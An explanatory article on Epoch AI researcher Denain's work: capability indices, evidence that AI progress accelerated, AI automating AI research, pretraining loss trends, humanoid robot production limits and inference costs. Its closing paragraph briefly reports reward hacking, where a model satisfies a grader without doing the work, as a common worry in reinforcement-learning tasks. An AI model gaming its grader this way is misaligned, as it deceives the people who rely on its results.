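Epoch has since added separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Models can rank differently on these scores than on the general one. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overall, 164 to 166, but led it on software engineering, 167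 to 164.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, splits the index into four abilities and places human groups on the same axes. By the summer of 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence. A single scale would hide that difference. This matters more for comparing models with people than for tracking the models' average progress, which Denain used the index for next.

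### Looking for a change of pace

One reason to build a long scale was to detect whether AI suddenly began to improve faster, as it might if AI systems took over AI research. To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose rate of improvement doubled at the start of 2027, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and added noise. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, their method took two to three months to detect the acceleration.

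The method also often detected accelerations that weren't there, on average in 38% of simulations without one and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to prompt closer investigation. On the real data, it estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

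Denain and Barry, who leads Epoch's work on the index, made the closer investigation in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). They used four measures of progress:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index they built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

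To each they fitted eight curves, where t is the time in years since the first model in the data:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A different level and pace for each group |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two with a break between them | At most one change of pace |
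| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | A rising pace, with p setting how fast it rises |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

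Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a stiff one, so Denain and Barry judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores over the next six months. They then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. They left out single models or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would perform best.

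Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, regardless of how the data was prepared. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. Denain and Barry suggest this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. They also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a real change of pace.

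They cautioned that the data did not establish a law of growth, because for any one measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split. A steady exponential and a one-time change of pace fit the past about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. They also noted that the three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. That makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

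The evidence is somewhat weaker because the measures overlap. FrontierMath and two other mathematics benchmarks feed both the ECI and the mathematics index, so agreement among the three measures is not three independent confirmations. Denain and Barry tested each curve on later data, but they chose the reasoning split in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had done well, which also weakens the evidence. The time horizon best addresses both concerns, because it uses METR's own tasks and METR had already suggested in 2025 that the horizon's doubling time had shortened from seven months to four during 2024.

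The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for what caused it. Denain and Barry note that the companies began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering questions, and written-out reasoning within the same few months, and the trend lines cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI updated the ECI trend in September 2026 and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The ratio of about 2.3 falls within the range from April. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already nearly five points above the one for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

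That jump may explain why Ho and colleagues had found a bend in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model existed. A curve that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time. The two lines from September 2026 meet in about February 2024 when extended backwards.

In the update, Epoch counted every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model, whether or not it was one. The comparison is therefore close to one between earlier and later models, and anything else that changed between the two periods could explain part of the difference.

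In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Barry changed how Epoch calculates the index, as described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method keeps the formula from the Rosetta Stone paper but produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. Epoch reports their average with a 90% interval. The method also lets some benchmarks be noisier than others and assumes less noise when a model's expected score is near 0% or 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed at 130 and 150 to define the scale.

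The intervals matter most for the highest-scoring models. In the September data, which still used the old method, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, but each had an interval more than five points wide. The intervals are this wide partly because of benchmark saturation. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, illustrates this with a simple model of FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% on Tier 4 would place an AI model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

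GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was almost exactly on the trend line. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 then gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The September trend had predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the record is only just within the interval. Part of the excess probably comes from the recalculation, since the November newsletter put GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than in September. If Fable 5.2 gained as much from the change, it was about three points, or eleven weeks, ahead of the trend.

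The new scores fit the April finding well. Two years after the first reasoning models, the index is still rising at more than twice its earlier rate. The new scores are too few, and too close to the change of method, to establish a second acceleration.

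## Views on AI research automation and the pace of change

If AI progress has sped up, AI itself may be one cause. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published figures on how much AI was helping their own researchers, and many people thought recursive self-improvement was close. Lambert began his interview with Denain by asking what measurements these predictions were based on.

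Denain did not think the published figures were strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration, or of AI taking over the whole job of an AI researcher. He was most struck by an OpenAI chart showing that researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, doubled every month. At that pace, spending would rise 64-fold in six months. He took this as some evidence that the researchers were getting a lot of value from the tool. But the chart counts only Codex, and some researchers may previously have used ChatGPT for the same work. Research output also doesn't rise in proportion to spending on a coding agent.

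He also doubted that staff at the two companies had seen some specific result that would alarm outsiders. He thought the public evidence of AI progress and the general case for such a feedback loop were enough reason to track it, but he was unsure how soon the loop would take hold.

Lambert, who has written an essay on the subject, *Lossy self-improvement*, is more sceptical. He placed Denain a step closer than himself to the faster scenarios. In the interview he asked how much of the new alarm came from evidence and how much from changes in company culture. That is a fair question, because colleagues who talk mostly to one another can grow more worried without learning anything new. Lambert also called the measurements very early and wondered whether they changed anything about the scale of the risk. Denain conceded much of this, saying it was unclear whether the recent talk reflected any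 dramatic change in the companies' internal figures. He said he felt very uncertain about existential risk.

### A task list for AI research

In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a way to do the tracking. The article appeared in the newsletter Gradient Updates. According to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, the newsletter's posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's. The same is true of most of Denain's work discussed below, except a formal report on robots.

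Forecasters usually predict the automation of AI research by extending a trend, such as the growth of computing power or METR's time horizon. Denain and his co-authors object that these trends track what is easy to measure. An AI model that can fine-tune a small language model may be unable to coordinate five projects in a million-line codebase when there is no clear test of success.

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks so broad that the first covers almost any problem involving computers. Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the cycle of research. The category "Run", for instance, covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large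 computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service to customers reliable. They rated each task by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Real speed-ups on parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large pieces of the work under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
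| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

With such a list, researchers could track the share of tasks that are automated, or see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. Companies could also sort their logs of AI use by task. That would make the Codex chart much more informative, since a rise in "writing experiment code" means something different from a rise in "deciding what experiment to run next".

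The three authors call the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. They don't know which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an explosion in capabilities. Some tasks, such as writing memos, may disappear because AI systems might not need to do them for one another, and future systems might do research in ways that no list of human tasks describes.

Counting automated tasks can also give a misleading picture of how much research speeds up. If AI does 90% of a researcher's work instantly and the other 10% still takes a person as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as fast, and no improvement on the automated tasks can raise that figure. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% would make research another ten times as fast. The last few tasks could therefore matter more than all the earlier ones, even though automating them would barely change an average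 rating.

### A possible early warning

Denain told Lambert that an early warning might be a sudden jump in "compute multipliers", which measure how much more a new method gets out of the same computing power. A team working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, may track these figures, so the company could predict better models before anyone had built them.

Two months later OpenAI published something close to this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models. During pretraining a model reads text and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss over a text is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. In a passage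 quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards and accepts that publishing it helps competitors.

Denain was one of the people who analysed the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR post written with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. (METR's site links Denain's name to a team page there, while Epoch AI still listed him on its own staff page in early October. It is not clear whether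 he has moved or works for both.)

This resembles the warning he had described, but loss differs from a compute multiplier because it falls both when a company finds better methods and when it trains a bigger model. The curve alone cannot separate the two effects. The steeper line also covers less than a year, and all the test text comes from OpenAI's own code.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. gw points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Releasing a backlog of human work alongside a delayed increase in computing power would produce such a bend. gw does not insist that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults the METR post for omitting it. The criticism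 is strong because the timing fits and the explanation requires no help from AI.

Loss also doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

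The reverse may have happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend and the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use long outputs. The improvement in loss is only a warning sign until it shows up in what finished models can do.

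Other evidence since the interview points more directly to AI speeding up research. On 5 November METR published an assessment of Anthropic. Tom Davidson, Denain's co-author on the 2023 survey of ways to improve trained models, took it as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that, at face value, AI is already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. He changed his view less on whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation, since that depends on how strongly each improvement feeds into the next.

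nostalgebraist, the blogger who introduced the logit lens, doubts this reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observing that each company's models sped up once, with OpenAI's starting to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. People attribute OpenAI's change to reinforcement learning for reasoning, because coding agents were still poor in 2024, so Anthropic's could be the same change arriving later. The capability trends alone cannot rule that out, which is a good reason to want task-by-task records of what AI does inside the companies.

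### How hard the technology is to build

Denain and Ho begin Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, later Denain's co-author at METR, that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research. But they complain that few people have worked out how hard the predicted technologies are to build.

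Denain and Ho want some researchers to choose one technology, define it concretely, specify how many AI workers to assume and what they can do, and then estimate the time or resources required. Engineers have long drawn up detailed designs for distant technologies. Denain and Ho would add explicit assumptions about AI and vary them to see how the estimate changes.

Denain and Ho answer the objection that the future is too uncertain for this with examples of past successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication by satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before it happened. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these cases to make their point and that the record might look far worse if all the failed attempts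 were counted.

Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho answer that a weaker AI can serve as a lower bound. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But smarter AIs might also complete projects that the expert-level ones could not. For those projects, Denain and Ho say only that the comparison would help identify the source of the disagreement.

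In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimated that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière did not trust that trend to continue, because buyers wanted most of these robots for research or marketing.

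They first looked at past surges in demand. The last column below shows the yearly growth factor after each surge divided by the factor before it.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
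| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière used a range of 1.4 to 2.2, excluding rubber and drones, which they considered less comparable. They imagined a surge at the end of 2027, when the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, an annual growth factor of about 2.5. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 or 2.2 and applying the result for three years gives about 9 million or 34 million robots a year, close to their range of 10 to 30 million.

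They then found that precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint, would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but the world makes about three million reducers of one important type each year. A humanoid needs six, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any reducers. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

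Given the limits on parts and factories, they considered 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. They thought more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Their estimate is therefore well below what the wartime comparisons suggest.

Some of the report's inputs are uncertain. To estimate the factory space needed, Denain and Rivière assumed that one American plant would reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, which is 12 to 40 times what it makes now. They also assumed that ordinary people run everything, and mostly left out robots that build robots. The report therefore covers only the cautious end of the range called for in the later essay.

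The essay's example suggests how much those assumptions could matter. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks. By Denain and Rivière's estimate, robot industries run by people would take five to 16 months to double after a surge in demand. The comparison is rough because the technologies differ.

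### The cost of thinking longer

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the main recent source of AI progress has lasting costs. Reasoning models do better partly because reinforcement learning has improved them and partly because they write far more before answering. A company pays for training once, but pays for inference (running the finished model) every time someone uses it.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing a Claude reasoning model with its presumed predecessor. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model gained 6 percentage points when its output was the same length, and another 28 when it wrote up to 30 times as much. Longer output accounted for 82% of the improvement on these problems, and for 63% and 92% on two other tests.

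Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord examined two charts that OpenAI had published with its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimated that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching the rise from 20% to 80% would require 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford that while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, because 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 10. Ord concluded that longer and costlier answers were the main way left to turn more computing power into better results.

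Denain replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which he wrote alone for Epoch AI. He agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that each use can be expensive at first. But he argued that the cost does not stay high, because smaller models catch up with bigger ones, companies train models to reason more briefly, and chips improve. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

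Denain's very rough overall estimate was that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. A task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Their data came partly from Epoch, so their finding is not fully independent of Denain's estimate. They also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, which is closer to Ord's point.

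He was just as doubtful about the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points. The result is also sensitive to rounding. Ord's own rounded scores give a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, and at that rate a 60-point gain would take about 4,000 times more, not 10,000. A later OpenAI chart, on which 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from 26% to 88%, fits Ord's figure better. Denain added that a better algorithm can more than double the slope, as one study had found at much smaller scales, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise when this stage was still cheap.

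Denain also pointed out weaknesses in his own argument. Models below a certain size may not be capable of general work, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle. The imitating models do especially well on benchmarks, so benchmark results may overstate how much costs have fallen.

Ord and Denain are partly answering different questions. Last year's capability gets cheap quickly, as Denain holds, but someone who always wants the newest will keep paying a high price because the newest keeps changing. Ord's larger conclusion also depended on pretraining having stalled, and the loss figures that Denain later helped to analyse suggest that it is progressing again, at least at OpenAI.

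### Evidence from outside the laboratories

Because AI companies publish little about their plans, Denain has looked for evidence of them in other sources. He and Campbell Hutcheson studied job advertisements at leading AI companies and found that posts concerned with bringing products to market were increasing fast. With Cheryl Wu and Ho, he inferred the strategies of Chinese laboratories from 1,604 job advertisements. When the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public, he and Wu used the new evidence to show that final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. With Chris Barber, a guest author, he gathered the views of 18 people, half by call and half in writing, on the simulated workplaces and automatically graded tasks that companies use for reinforcement learning. They said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000.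 One outside estimate puts the computing power spent on each task at about $2,400, so a cheap, bad task can waste more than its price. The most common worry was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the work. Many of the 18 sell these tasks or work for companies that buy them, so their prices and market forecasts deserve more caution than their descriptions of how the training works.
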